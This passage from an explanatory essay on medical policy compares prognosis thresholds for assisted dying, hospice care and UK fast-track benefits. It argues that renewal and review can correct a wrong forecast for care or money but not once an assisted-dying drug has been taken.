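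When the forecast decides only how many steps a patient goes through, as in Belgium, the choice of threshold matters less than under an all-or-nothing limit. Belgian health workers interviewed for *Ethical perspectives regarding Euthanasia, including in the context of adult psychiatry* disagreed about whether the extra steps were fair. Those in favour said doctors can be nearly certain about the terminally ill but can only make rough estimates for others. Those against found the line arbitrary because it is vague and doctors judge it subjectively. A few said that how much a person can bear matters more than the prognosis.

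### Why renewal works for hospice care and benefits

The same rule gives very different thresholds for care and money. Suppose that refusing hospice care to a dying patient is four times as bad as paying for someone who lives longer than expected. Patients should then qualify if their chance of dying within six months is at least 20%. All 1,000 patients in the example meet that threshold, because even those whom the doctors expected to survive have a 24% chance. Britain's fast-track benefits form relies on a question that identifies a group of whom perhaps 40% die within the year. Using that question is reasonable if refusing a dying claimant is at least one and a half times as bad as paying someone who lives longer.

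Renewal limits the harm from setting a low threshold. When a hospice patient or a benefits claimant outlives the forecast, the error becomes clear while the decision can still be changed, and the person has received care or money in the meantime.

Assisted dying allows the same correction only until the patient takes the drug. Reviews can protect people who wait, but those people were already the most likely to find out on their own that the forecast was wrong. A patient who takes the drug in the second month never reaches a review in the sixth, so her only protection is whatever the doctors did before they gave her the drug.
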